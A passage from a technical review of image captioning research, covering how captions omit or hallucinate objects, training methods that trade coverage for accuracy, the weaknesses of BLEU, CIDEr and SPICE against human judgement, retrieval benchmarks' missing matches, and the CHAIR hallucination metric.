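The method therefore depends on how training starts and on each classifier's inputs. During the first two of four passes through the data, Misra and colleagues fixed r as if people mention everything that is present and nothing that is absent. This makes h equal to v, so v begins as a plain classifier. Only in the last two passes does r start to account for the missing mentions.

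In the main version, v also makes a separate prediction for each cell of a 12 × 12 grid over the image, and the object counts as present if v detects it in any cell. The other classifier, r, uses one average over the whole image, which suits it to judging context, such as whether the picture shows a party.

These assumptions are sensible, but they don't guarantee that v measures presence. The method probably works worst for objects that people almost never mention, because v has few positive examples to learn from in the first two passes.

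### What the method achieved

Misra and colleagues tested v on the 73 COCO object categories that their word list covered, using object annotations that they had not used in training. They scored it by mean average precision, which here measures how well a classifier ranks images with an object above images without it.

| Training | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Plain classifier, captions | 63.7 |
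| Two-part model, captions, scored on h | 66.5 |
| Two-part model, captions, scored on v | 66.8 |
| Classifier trained on the true object labels | 76.3 |

The method closed about a quarter of the gap between training on captions and training on true labels. Testing with v or h gave similar results, so most of the gain came from training the two parts together. Misra and colleagues say the difference is small because the 73 categories have less label noise for large objects than the full list of 1,000 words does.

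Estimating r from each image helped more than using one fixed r per word. On the task of predicting all 1,000 caption words, the plain classifier scored 34.0, the version with a fixed r per word scored 34.3, and the version that estimated r from each image scored 36.3. A plain classifier with as many parameters as the two-part model scored 33.8, so the gain didn't come from the model's size.

The score rose from 5.7 to 11.2 on about 89,000 user-tagged Flickr photographs. That test compared predictions with other users' tags, so the higher score shows that the model predicts tags better, but not that it is better at recognising what is in the picture.

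These results come from image networks of the mid-2010s. Current vision-language models do not have separate v and r values that researchers can inspect, so they need other methods to find out whether a model detected an object that it left out of its caption.

### Expecting objects that are not there

Misra and colleagues' model treats each word separately, but a system that writes whole captions also learns which objects usually appear together. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (Biten, Gomez and Karatzas, 2021) gives the example of a man on a beach holding a clock. Two captioning models of the time, UpDown and AoA, described him with a surfboard and a frisbee.

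To weaken such associations, the researchers added a list of the objects in the image to each model's input. They then swapped one object for another in both the list and the caption, so that "a person is playing with a dog" could become "a fork is playing with a dog". The most effective version chose pairs of objects that had rarely occurred together and kept updating its counts of how often they did. During training, each model saw the original caption or an altered one with equal probability.

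| Share of captions naming an absent object | UpDown | AoA |
|---|---|---|
| Image features only | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| With object labels from a detector | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| With detector labels and swapped captions | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| With correct labels and swapped captions | 3.6% | 2.7% |

Supplying the labels alone produced most of the improvement. The swaps had a larger effect when the labels were correct. Correct labels without swaps gave 4.5% for UpDown and 4.4% for AoA. Biten and colleagues attribute the remaining 2 to 3% mainly to errors in the image features.

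There is also more direct evidence that unusual combinations of objects cause errors. About 24% of the test images contain a pair of objects that appear together fewer than 200 times in COCO, and the original models hallucinated about two percentage points more often on these images.

Training on swapped captions also made the models rely more on the labels than on the image. Without image features, the UpDown model trained on swapped captions named an absent object in 20.2% of its captions, compared with 35.8% for the one trained without swaps. The swaps sometimes garbled the captions too, as in "A woman is a pair of scissors in a brown".

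### Objects that a model detects but does not mention

*PatchGate* (Ko, Jung and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of omitted objects in the internal states of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model from 2023. The model divides an image into 576 patches and processes each one through 32 layers. In each of the last 11 layers, *PatchGate* applies the model's word-prediction step to every patch to find the word closest to its internal state. An object's evidence score is the highest probability its word gets across all patches and all 11 layers. *PatchGate* computes this score before the model receives a prompt or writes anything.

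They then compared the scores with the model's captions. Among objects that a caption did not mention, a visible object scored higher than an absent one 89% of the time (chance is 50%). Among objects that it did mention, the scores separated real from hallucinated ones about as well (88%). In its caption for a photograph of a hotel room, the model left out a lamp that scored 1.00 and added a couch that scored about 0.

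PatchGate uses these scores while the model writes the caption, without retraining it. It raises the probability of well-supported objects that the caption has not yet named and lowers the probability of objects with little support. In the hotel room example, a small increase was enough to add the lamp to the caption. Ko and colleagues tested the method on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with lists of visible objects.

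| LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER | Visible objects mentioned | Mentioned objects that are absent | Captions with any absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 7.5% | 31.4% |
| Only raising supported objects | 54.8% | 6.7% | 34.6% |
| Only lowering unsupported objects | 50.3% | 6.2% | 29.5% |
| Both | 56.0% | 6.6% | 34.3% |

The captions became more complete, and a smaller share of the objects in them were wrong, but more captions contained at least one error. Ko and colleagues point to mistakes in AMBER's annotations, such as a visible sun marked as absent. These mistakes may not explain the whole rise, because captions that name more objects also have more chances to include a wrong one.

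Coverage rose less for other models. The share of visible objects mentioned in captions rose from 58.8% to 60.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 53.8% to 54.5% for InstructBLIP-7B.

LLaVA-1.5-7B therefore omits some objects even though its internal states contain strong evidence of them. The study doesn't trace the cause, though training on descriptions that omit such objects is a plausible one. A low score also doesn't prove that the model failed to detect an object. The word list has only 1,560 entries because it is limited to words that the model handles as a single unit of text.

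### Training that rewards saying less

Efforts to reduce hallucination can make omission worse, because a model can avoid errors by naming fewer things. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that change how a model writes without retraining it. Lower hallucination tended to go with lower coverage of the visible objects, with correlations of 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, a similar intervention cut the average caption from 61.1 words to 29.6 and the share of labelled objects mentioned from 78% to 70%.

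The same 2026 paper also compared the two versions under a limit of 64 tokens (units of text). The share of captions with a hallucinated object still fell, from 28.0% to 21.5%, so the length limit doesn't account for all the improvement.

In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several captions for an image and training reinforces the better ones. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three standard methods and scored the results by the harmonic mean of accuracy (the share of named objects that are in the image) and coverage (the share of objects in the image that are named). On COCO, the original model scored 73.2, and the three methods lowered this to 66.5, 65.1 and 51.8. When training penalised only hallucination, the hallucination rate fell to 4%, but coverage collapsed.

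Long and colleagues blame two features of the training. COCO's labels cover so few objects that many correct statements get no credit, and standard methods give each caption a single score, so one wrong object counts against everything else in the caption.

The researchers built DOPA, which records whether each of 160 objects is present in each of 5,000 COCO training images. Qwen3.6-27B labelled the images, marking an average of 10.75 objects as present in each, about three times the number of categories per image in COCO's own labels. People then checked 30 random images for each object, and the researchers revised the instructions and relabelled until a new sample had no errors.

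This check can miss errors. An object label with a 5% error rate would pass about one time in five. Nearly half of the 160 objects are marked in fewer than 2% of the images, so a random sample of 30 images would usually contain no marked example of any one of these objects.

Their training method, SCAPO, scores each part of a sentence separately. A part that names a new, real object earns 1, a part with any absent object loses 1, and a part that names no listed object loses 0.1. For example, the cake photograph, which has no vase, might get the caption "A woman cuts a cake, a window is behind her, and a vase stands on the table." The part about the woman earns 1 and the part about the vase loses 1, whether or not the object list includes windows. The part about the window loses 0.1 with COCO's labels, which don't include windows, and earns 1 with any list that does.

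| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | COCO labels: absent / covered | DOPA labels: absent / covered | AMBER: absent / covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.1% / 64.3% | 11.8% / 50.5% | 4.9% / 64.0% |
| SCAPO, trained on COCO labels | 13.9% / 78.8% | 11.6% / 52.0% | 4.6% / 66.1% |
| SCAPO, trained on DOPA labels | 13.4% / 73.7% | 9.4% / 69.6% | 4.8% / 73.2% |

In each pair, the first figure is the share of named objects that are absent, and the second is the share of visible objects that the captions name. Training on COCO's labels raised coverage of COCO's categories by 14.5 points but coverage of the wider list by only 1.5. The model evidently learned to mention the objects it could be rewarded for under those labels. AMBER gives the fairest comparison because neither set of training labels comes from it. On AMBER, the DOPA version's coverage was 9.2 points higher than the original's, and its hallucination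 rate was almost the same. The combined score on COCO also rose for the newer Qwen3-VL, but by less, from 72.8 to 76.2.

### Telling brevity from failure to see

A model that names fewer objects may be ending its captions sooner, leaving out objects it has detected, or failing to detect some objects. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other researchers had trained to prefer captions with fewer hallucinations, using 500 images from COCO's 2014 validation set.

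| Model | Object mentions that are wrong | Labelled categories mentioned | Categories named per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 89.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 77.6 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75.1 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 83.5 |

Caption length is a poor guide here. RLAIF-V writes slightly longer captions than the original model but names a third fewer categories.

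Lee then made the original model more likely to end its caption at each step, until it mentioned the same share of labelled categories as each trained version. Without any training, this reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's reduction in wrong mentions, 77% of CHAIR-DPO's and 86% of CSR's. HA-DPO's reduction was too small for a reliable estimate. Some of the improvement is real, since RLAIF-V remained 4.3 points better than the original model at equal coverage.

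When made to write longer captions, the RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR models recovered only 2 to 9% of the object coverage they had lost through training, and at least 94% of the extra object mentions repeated a category already in the caption. So although early stopping reproduces much of the effect of the training, the trained models aren't simply stopping early.

The original model's caption of the same image named 47 to 48% of the labelled categories that these three models missed. The image therefore contained enough information for a closely related model to name those objects, which suggests a change in what the trained models mention or can retrieve. This doesn't show that they still detect the objects internally. Finding out would require running a test like Ko and colleagues' on the trained versions.

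Some of the original model's successes may also be guesses from context. Of the categories that only the original model named in a second set of 500 images, just 39 to 42% were both in the image and missing from the trained models' captions. Adding the ones it was most confident about brought coverage back to within a point of the original, but more than half of the added categories were wrong.

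## Scoring captions against human references

The main automatic scores in captioning research since 2015 have been BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE. All five compare a model's caption with the human reference captions, without using the image. Because the references leave out so much, a model that names more of what is in an image does not necessarily score better.

### How the five scores work

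BLEU comes from machine translation. It splits the model's caption into n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, and finds the share that also occur in a reference:

pₙ = matched n-grams / all n-grams in the caption.

An n-gram counts as matched at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference, so a caption can't gain by repeating a word. BLEU-4, the usual version, combines runs of one to four words:

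BLEU-4 = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

The factor b penalises short captions. It is 1 when the caption is longer than the reference closest to it in length, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the caption's length and r is that reference's length. Published BLEU scores come from adding up the matches and lengths over a whole test set before dividing, because four-word matches are too rare in a single caption to give a stable result.

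For the invented cake photograph, a model might write "A woman cutting a cake on a table". All eight words occur in the references, so p₁ is 8/8. If the model adds "with chairs, a bottle and a clock behind her", the caption has 17 words and p₁ falls to 10/17. Every added detail is true, but only "with" and "and" match. The two added uses of "a" don't count as matches because the caption now contains "a" five times and no reference contains it more than three times. BLEU also doesn't distinguish true additions from false ones, so replacing "clock" with "parrot" would give the same score.

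METEOR matches the caption's words to those of the best-matching reference, counting stems, synonyms and paraphrases as matches. Its score combines precision and recall, with a penalty when the matched words are scattered. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the caption and a reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. Its score combines the sequence's length as a fraction of the caption's length and as a fraction of the reference's.

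CIDEr was designed for image captions and gives more weight to informative words. The weight of an n-gram in a sentence is

frequency in the sentence × log(number of images / number of images whose references contain it).

The word "a" therefore counts for almost nothing and "giraffe" for a lot. A caption c and a reference s each become a list of weights, g(c) and g(s), and CIDEr measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Chen and colleagues adopted a variant called CIDEr-D for COCO's evaluation server, and papers that report "CIDEr" usually mean this variant. For n-grams of one length and m references it is

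CIDEr-Dₙ = (10/m) × Σⱼ e^(−(l(c) − l(sⱼ))² / 2σ²) × [min(g(c), g(sⱼ)) · g(sⱼ)] / (‖g(c)‖ ‖g(sⱼ)‖),

where l is a sentence's length in words and σ is 6. The final score averages the results for n from 1 to 4, and most papers multiply it by 100. The minimum and the exponential factor are there to stop people gaming the score with repeated words or odd lengths.

The exponential factor affects detailed captions most. Against a nine-word reference, it is 0.99 for the eight-word cake caption and 0.41 for the 17-word one, so it cuts the longer caption's credit by more than half regardless of which words match. Against a ten-word reference, it reduces a 20-word caption's credit to 25% and a 30-word caption's to 0.4%.

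Naming an object that an image's references leave out also lowers the score more if captions of other images rarely mention that object. Suppose a caption uses exactly the same words as a reference, and its list of weights has a length of 2 as a vector. The cosine, which measures the agreement between the two lists, is then 1. Adding "clock" with a weight of 3 lowers it to 2/√13, or 0.55, while adding a common word with a weight of 0.5 lowers it only to 0.97.

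In *SPICE*, Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) set out to score captions by their meaning instead of their wording. They point out that "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" share five words in a row but describe very different images, while two COCO captions of the same pot of vegetables have no words in common.

SPICE uses a parser to turn each sentence into a set of facts, which can be objects (cake), attributes (cake, decorated) or relations (woman, cut, cake). It merges the facts from all the references and compares them with the caption's facts, counting synonyms as matches:

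P = matched facts / facts in the caption,

R = matched facts / facts in the references,

SPICE = 2PR / (P + R).

The five cake references contain about 20 different facts. The short caption has five, all of which match, so precision is 1, recall is 0.25 and SPICE is 0.40. The longer caption adds three objects and three relations that no reference contains, which lowers the score to 0.32.

| | "A woman cutting a cake on a table" | The same, "with chairs, a bottle and a clock behind her" |
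|---|---|---|
| Words | 8 | 17 |
| p₁ | 8/8 | 10/17 |
| BLEU-4 for this caption alone | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| CIDEr-D length factor, nine-word reference | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| SPICE, parsed by hand | 0.40 | 0.32 |

SPICE scores fall the least because the metric has no length penalty. It still counts any true detail that the references don't mention as an error, and it doesn't check whether a sentence is grammatical.

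### What people score

Chen and colleagues scored their extra human caption for each test image against both the c5 and the c40 references, as if a model had written it.

| Human captions | 5 references | 40 references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.663 | 0.880 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.217 | 0.471 |
| METEOR | 0.252 | 0.335 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.484 | 0.626 |
| CIDEr-D | 0.854 | 0.910 |

BLEU-4 more than doubles when captions are scored against 40 references instead of five, while CIDEr-D rises by only 7%. BLEU counts a phrase as a match if any reference contains it, so each extra reference raises the chance of a match. If 2% of writers would use a certain four-word phrase, the chance that at least one reference contains it is 10% with five references and 55% with 40. CIDEr-D averages over the references, so adding more from the same kind of writers makes the average more precise but not systematically higher.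 Its small rise may come from the word weights, which depend on the references, or from the images, since the c40 set covers only 5,000 of them.

Averaging also explains how a model can beat the human score without describing images better than people do. Suppose half of all writers would describe a picture with sentence A, 30% with B and 20% with C, and a score counts only identical sentences. Two randomly chosen writers would match 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time, while a model that always writes A would match a random writer 50% of the time. The most common answer always does at least as well as a random human answer, because the sum of the squared shares can't exceed the largest share.

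If 26% of writers mention the chairs in a picture, a caption that leaves them out agrees with the other 74%. The safest way to score well is therefore to mention only what most people mention. Developers also tune many captioning systems directly to raise CIDEr, which further favours typical captions.

Models passed the human CIDEr score early. In *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) scored one randomly chosen caption for each COCO image against the other four and got a CIDEr score of 87.6. In the same comparison, Show and Tell, a 2015 system, scores 97.2, and BLIP-2, a 2023 model fine-tuned on COCO captions, scores 146.0.

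### How well the scores agree with people

Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, tested whether such models really were better. For each of 500 Karpathy test images, they rated one human caption and four machine captions without knowing which was which. Using a protocol called THumB, they scored each caption from 1 to 5 for precision, meaning how accurate it was, and from 1 to 5 for recall, meaning how much of the important information it covered. The total is the average of the two scores, minus penalties for problems such as bad grammar.

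| | Precision | Recall | Total | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 111.5 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 141.8 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 138.4 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 128.5 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 110.7 |

CIDEr ranked the four models in the right order but placed the human captions fourth of five. On COCO's public leaderboard at the time, which ranked entries by CIDEr with 40 references, human captions came 250th. The gap between people and models was larger for recall than for precision. One photograph showed a rainbow created by a burst fire hydrant. The human caption mentioned the rainbow and scored 120.5 on CIDEr, while a machine caption that left it out scored 205.2.

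The human CIDEr score is higher here than the 87.6 that Sarto and colleagues report. The two tests used different samples of images, and CIDEr takes its word weights from the sample, so CIDEr scores are comparable only within one test.

THumB's recall score covers only important information, and a caption that lists every detail loses half a point for wordiness. Four of the researchers did the rating, though they agreed closely with each other. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since all four models date from 2021 or earlier, but it is still clear evidence that a model could beat humans on CIDEr without writing better captions.

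Anderson and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgements of the 15 entries to COCO's 2015 captioning challenge, plus human captions. Across these 16 sources, the correlation with the share of captions that people judged as good as a human's or better was 0.88 for SPICE, 0.53 for METEOR, 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.05 for BLEU-4. For ratings of how detailed the captions were, the correlation was 0.46 for SPICE, −0.21 for CIDEr and −0.63 for BLEU-4, so sources with more detailed captions tended to get lower BLEU-4 scores. CIDEr's negative correlation is not statistically significant, and with only 16 sources, the human captions alone could have a large effect on all of these numbers.

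Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison so far in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*. They read 314 papers from 15 conferences and journals and found 71 automatic metrics, but most of the papers relied on the usual five. Only 94 papers included any human evaluation, and only six of those reported how well the raters agreed. They then compared 20 common metrics with several sets of human ratings.

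The table gives some of the results. The first three columns show correlations with human ratings of captions, multiplied by 100, and are comparable only within a column. The last column shows how often the metric scored a machine's caption lower than a version corrected by a person, as a share of all such pairs.

| Metric | Composite | THumB | Polaris | Prefers the corrected caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
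| BLEU-4 | 30.6 | 10.4 | 46.2 | 49.8% |
| ROUGE | 32.5 | 18.7 | 46.2 | 53.1% |
| METEOR | 39.0 | 18.5 | 51.2 | 66.3% |
| CIDEr | 37.5 | 22.4 | 52.1 | 54.3% |
| SPICE | 40.4 | 21.0 | 50.9 | 67.6% |
| CLIPScore | 53.8 | 31.9 | 51.5 | 80.8% |
| BLIP2Score | 61.5 | 44.9 | 53.7 | 76.1% |
| EnsembEval | 61.7 | 46.6 | 58.8 | 81.4% |

BLEU-4 did no better than chance at recognising a corrected caption, and CIDEr did only slightly better. CLIPScore and BLIP2Score measure how well a caption fits the image without using references, relying instead on models trained on images paired with text. They did better on almost every test, although CLIPScore was slightly behind CIDEr on the Polaris ratings.

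The researchers combined nine metrics into a weighted ensemble, EnsembEval, in which CIDEr and ROUGE have negative weights. When EnsembEval agreed with people better than the individual metrics did, the caption often mentioned something the references left out. For example, one caption correctly mentions a blanket that isn't in any reference. A reference-based metric scored it low and BLIP2Score scored it high, while people's ratings fell in between, as they typically do for such captions. Raters evidently care about which details a caption includes, as well as whether they are true, so a metric that gave full credit for every true detail would also disagree with them.

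### Long captions and recent models

Current vision-language models usually write much longer captions than COCO's annotators did. Sarto and colleagues ran several models with the prompt "Briefly describe the image" and again with each model's default prompt. They report CIDEr alongside PAC-S++, a metric that, like CLIPScore, compares the caption with the image.

| | Average words | CIDEr | PAC-S++ |
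|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions | 10.4 | 87.6 | 0.710 |
| InstructBLIP, brief | 10.2 | 142.2 | 0.721 |
| InstructBLIP, default | 43.3 | 2.8 | 0.738 |
| LLaVA-1.5, brief | 14.5 | 69.6 | 0.707 |
| LLaVA-1.5, default | 49.5 | 0.3 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3.2, brief | 22.2 | 46.0 | 0.734 |
| Llama-3.2, default | 31.4 | 30.5 | 0.736 |
| IDEFICS-3, default | 123.6 | 8.3 | 0.697 |

InstructBLIP's CIDEr score falls from 142.2, close to the best in the comparison, to 2.8 when the prompt changes. The length factor is enough to explain this drop. It also explains how IDEFICS-3, in the last row, could score higher than LLaVA-1.5 despite writing far longer captions, which is possible only if a minority of its captions were short. Among models that write long captions, CIDEr therefore partly measures how often they happen to write short ones.

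In *X-Fusion* (2025), long captions from the model InternVL got a CIDEr of 0.00001 when scored against COCO's human captions. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on training models to write longer captions, calls CIDEr "highly unreliable" for evaluating them.

Recent models that write short captions don't stand out on these scores either. *Adjudicated Captioning* (2026) reports a CIDEr score of 77.1 on the Karpathy test split for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small 2025 model that was given similar captions as help. This is lower than both the 2015 system's score and the human score. The models that lead on CIDEr were fitted to COCO's style and this one was not, so its lower score doesn't mean that it recognizes less in an image.

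The older scores are still used. *VisionPangu* (2026) presents a small model designed for detailed descriptions and tests it on 600 images from COCO's 2017 validation set with BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L. It interprets the model's higher BLEU and ROUGE-L scores as a sign of richer descriptions, but the comparison with human ratings gives little support for interpreting BLEU that way.

Sarto and colleagues conclude that image-based metrics such as PAC-S++ remain reliable for long captions because their scores hardly change with length, but a metric with stable scores can still rank captions wrongly. In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) tested the ranking directly. They collected 6,522 human votes between pairs of detailed captions written by 14 models and by people. The images came from DOCCI, a collection with long human descriptions, and voters were told to judge accuracy and coverage,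 punish hallucination and not favour length.

| Method | Agrees with the human vote on a pair | Correlation with the human ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.57 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | −0.28 |
| SPICE | 41.7% | 0.28 |
| BLEU-4 | 47.4% | 0.42 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.79 |
| Always prefer the longer caption | 58.5% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with human descriptions | 62.7% | 0.94 |
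| A second human | 68.3% | not applicable |

CLIPScore and CIDEr tended to rank the models in the opposite order from people. Always choosing the longer caption matched people's preferences more often than any of the traditional metrics did. These results are stronger evidence than the stability of PAC-S++, although Cheng and colleagues did not test PAC-S++. CIDEr failed here even with long, careful references, so its problems don't come only from COCO's short captions. People can word the same detailed description in too many ways for phrase matching to work.

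In the same votes, GPT-4o's captions did as well as the human descriptions or better. THumB had found that captions from 2021 models were worse than human ones. The later result is more impressive because DOCCI's human descriptions were much more thorough than COCO's.

### What has replaced the old scores

One replacement is to ask a strong model which of two captions is better. Cheng and colleagues turned this into an automatic benchmark, CapArena-Auto, in which GPT-4o compares a model's captions of 600 images with those of three other models, for about $4 per test. Its rankings correlated at 0.94 with human rankings. GPT-4o was also one of the three comparison models, so it sometimes judged its own captions. GPT-4o's estimates of a model's win rate were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.2 for METEOR. It agreed with people less often when the two captions came from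 models of similar quality, 56% of the time compared with 62% for a second human. It is therefore better at ranking models than at judging single captions.

A second approach counts how many questions about an image a reader can answer from the caption alone. This measures omission more directly than comparing the caption with references. In *CaptionQA* (2025), GPT-5 scored 90.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 90.1%. GPT-5 did 5 to 14 points worse, depending on the type of image, when the answers had to come from its caption instead of the image. Weaker models lost more. LLaVA-OneVision-7B was about 9 points behind GPT-5 when both answered from the image, but 32.3 points behind when the answers came from their captions, so its captions evidently left out much of what it could recognize in the images.

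*CapProbe* (2026) has a judge use a model's caption to answer dozens of questions about every part of a scene. Gemini-3.1-Pro led with 68.7% correct, ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus, while the open models Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3-VL-235B reached 61.9% and 58.4%. The models differed mainly in coverage, meaning how often their captions contained enough information for the judge to answer. Gemini's captions were the longest among the commercial models, at 561 tokens against 222 for GPT-5.5, and conveyed only about half as much per token. Which model is better depends on whether the reader wants complete or concise captions. Gemini and GPT models wrote the questions, which may favour captions from the same families.

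Researchers have also built new metrics for long captions. Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025), in *VELA*, collected 32,246 human judgements of long captions for 7,805 images, covering descriptiveness, relevance and fluency separately. Their metric predicted these judgements better than existing metrics or people did. *Painting with Words* (2025) compares captions with very detailed human descriptions of 400 images. It found that detailed references, whether people or GPT-4o wrote them, gave better agreement with human raters.

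These replacements mostly use their own images and questions, so they don't give a single score that can be compared with ten years of COCO results. They also depend on a judge model that can make mistakes about the image or go out of date. But any of them is better evidence for comparing two current models than a difference in CIDEr.

### Retrieval and the matches COCO does not list

Researchers also use COCO's captions to test retrieval. A model has to find a caption's photograph among the 5,000 Karpathy test images, or find one of a photograph's five captions among 25,000. The usual score is recall at K (R@K), the share of searches that put a correct item among the first K results. R@1 is the strictest version.

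Only the photograph a caption was written for counts as correct, but a caption that leaves out most of a scene fits many photographs. "A man that is standing up and has a tennis racquet" describes many of COCO's tennis pictures. If eight photographs fitted a caption equally well, even a perfect model would rank the original first only one time in eight. The other seven are false negatives, correct answers that the benchmark marks as wrong.

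Parekh, Baldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Crisscrossed Captions*, looked for captions that also fit images other than the ones they were written for. They used the similarity between captions to choose pairs of images, and the similarity between images to choose pairs of captions, then used these pairs to find possible matches. Five people rated each of 267,095 pairs from 0 to 5, and a caption and image counted as a match if their average rating was 3 or more.

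The new matches raised several models' recall scores by 1 to 3 points. For example, the best model's R@1 for finding an image from a caption rose from 39.7% to 41.7%. Captions of the same image also differ from each other, with an average rating of only 3.0 for two captions of one image, compared with 4.85 for a caption and its own image. One writer might describe a living room's furniture and rug, while another describes the dog on the sofa.

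Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ECCV Caption*, found many more matches between captions and images. For each of 1,332 captions and 1,261 images from the test set, they collected the top five results from each of five retrieval models. People then checked 43,200 of these pairs and accepted 21,995, about half. Chun and colleagues removed some faulty items and added the matches from Crisscrossed Captions.

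| | Correct images for 1,332 captions | Correct captions for 1,261 images |
|---|---|---|
| Original COCO | 1,332 | 6,305 |
| Crisscrossed Captions | 1,895 | 8,906 |
| ECCV Caption | 11,279 | 22,550 |

In this sample, a caption has an average of 8.5 correct images instead of one, and an image has 17.9 correct captions instead of five. These totals include pairs that people called only partly right, so some matches are worse than the original. The original image often fits best, which is probably why models reach much higher R@1 scores than the one-in-eight example suggests. The totals leave out any match that no model proposed and Crisscrossed Captions had not already found, so the true numbers could be higher.

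Because each search had several correct answers, Chun and colleagues could also use a better score than R@1. Mean average precision at R (mAP@R) covers the first R results, where R is the number of correct answers, and is higher when more of them are correct and the correct ones rank higher. For a caption with eight correct images, a model that gets only the first result wrong scores 0 on R@1 and 66.0 on mAP@R, while a model that gets only the first result right scores 100 on R@1 and 12.5 on mAP@R. In 3,200 human comparisons between such lists, people strongly preferred those with only the first result wrong.

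They then tested 25 models with both the old and the new scores. The ranks in this table are out of 25, and the scores are averaged over both search directions.

| Model | R@1 on original COCO, 5,000 images | mAP@R on ECCV Caption |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 73.1 (1st) | 40.5 (6th) |
| VinVL | 66.4 (2nd) | 40.8 (5th) |
| VSRN | 46.7 (11th) | 42.3 (2nd) |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.4 (12th) | 28.0 (21st) |
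| PCME, retrained | 39.5 (16th) | 41.7 (3rd) |

BLIP led the original benchmark by almost 7 points and came sixth on the new one. Across all 25 models, the rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order) was 0.39, so about three in ten pairs of models swapped places. The extra matches in Crisscrossed Captions left the order of the models unchanged (a correlation of 1.00). Using the ECCV Caption matches but keeping R@1 as the metric gave a correlation of 0.65, so both the larger set of matches and the better metric changed the rankings.

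The new rankings are also biased, because Chun and colleagues could count a match only if a model proposed it or the earlier dataset contained it. They show that the choice of proposing models can shift the results. Two of their five proposers, VSRN and the retrained PCME, came second and third on mAP@R, although another, a version of CLIP, came 23rd. Three of the five had learned image-text matching only from COCO, so the matches may favour models with similar training. BLIP's sixth place is a reason to doubt that it was far ahead of the others, but it doesn't prove that VSRN was better.

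Newer retrieval work checks results on the original matches against the corrected ones. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) reports that its method raised R@1 for finding images from captions by 10.2 points for one CLIP-type model on original COCO, by the same amount with Crisscrossed Captions, and by 7.8 points with ECCV Caption. For a second model the gains were 8.0, 8.0 and 4.8 points. R@1 improved under every set of labels, but the gains were a quarter to two-fifths smaller with ECCV Caption, the most complete set. The ECCV Caption test used only 643 of that set's captions, which is too few to separate versions of the method that differ by about a point.

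## Checking captions for objects that are not there

The five standard scores treat a true detail missing from the references the same as an invented one. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) separates the two by comparing captions with COCO's object annotations as well as its reference captions. Its score, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), measures how often a model mentions objects that are not in the image, so lower is better.

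### The procedure

CHAIR has four steps:

1. Split the caption into words and make each one singular, so that "chairs" becomes "chair".
2. Use a list of synonyms to turn the words into COCO categories. For example, "player" becomes person. Two-word names stay together, so "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog. Words that match no category drop out.
3. Build the image's true set, which contains every category with a mask in the image and every category that steps 1 and 2 find in the reference captions.
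4. Count each mentioned category outside the true set as hallucinated.

The results give a per-object rate and a per-sentence rate:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned,

CHAIRs = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences.

The synonym list prevents some false alarms. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) gives the example of an image whose references mention only a puppy. Without the list, CHAIR would count the correct word "dog" as a hallucination. The list also maps "chihuahua" and "poodle" to dog, so CHAIR can't detect when a caption gets the breed wrong.

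The set of objects counted as present in an image should combine the segmentation masks and the reference captions, because each misses some objects. COCO's annotators outlined dining tables, but people also write "table" for a coffee table or a side table, which have no masks. Caption writers leave out much of what the annotators outlined. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone gave higher hallucination rates, and that most of the extra objects counted as hallucinated were actually in the image.

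Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, collected objects that five vision-language models reported in COCO images but that had no mask there. CHAIR, which also uses the reference captions, counted 92% of these objects as hallucinated for LLaVA-1.5 but only 64 to 74% for the four newer models. About three in ten of the newer models' apparent hallucinations were therefore probably things that a caption writer had mentioned and the object annotators had not marked.

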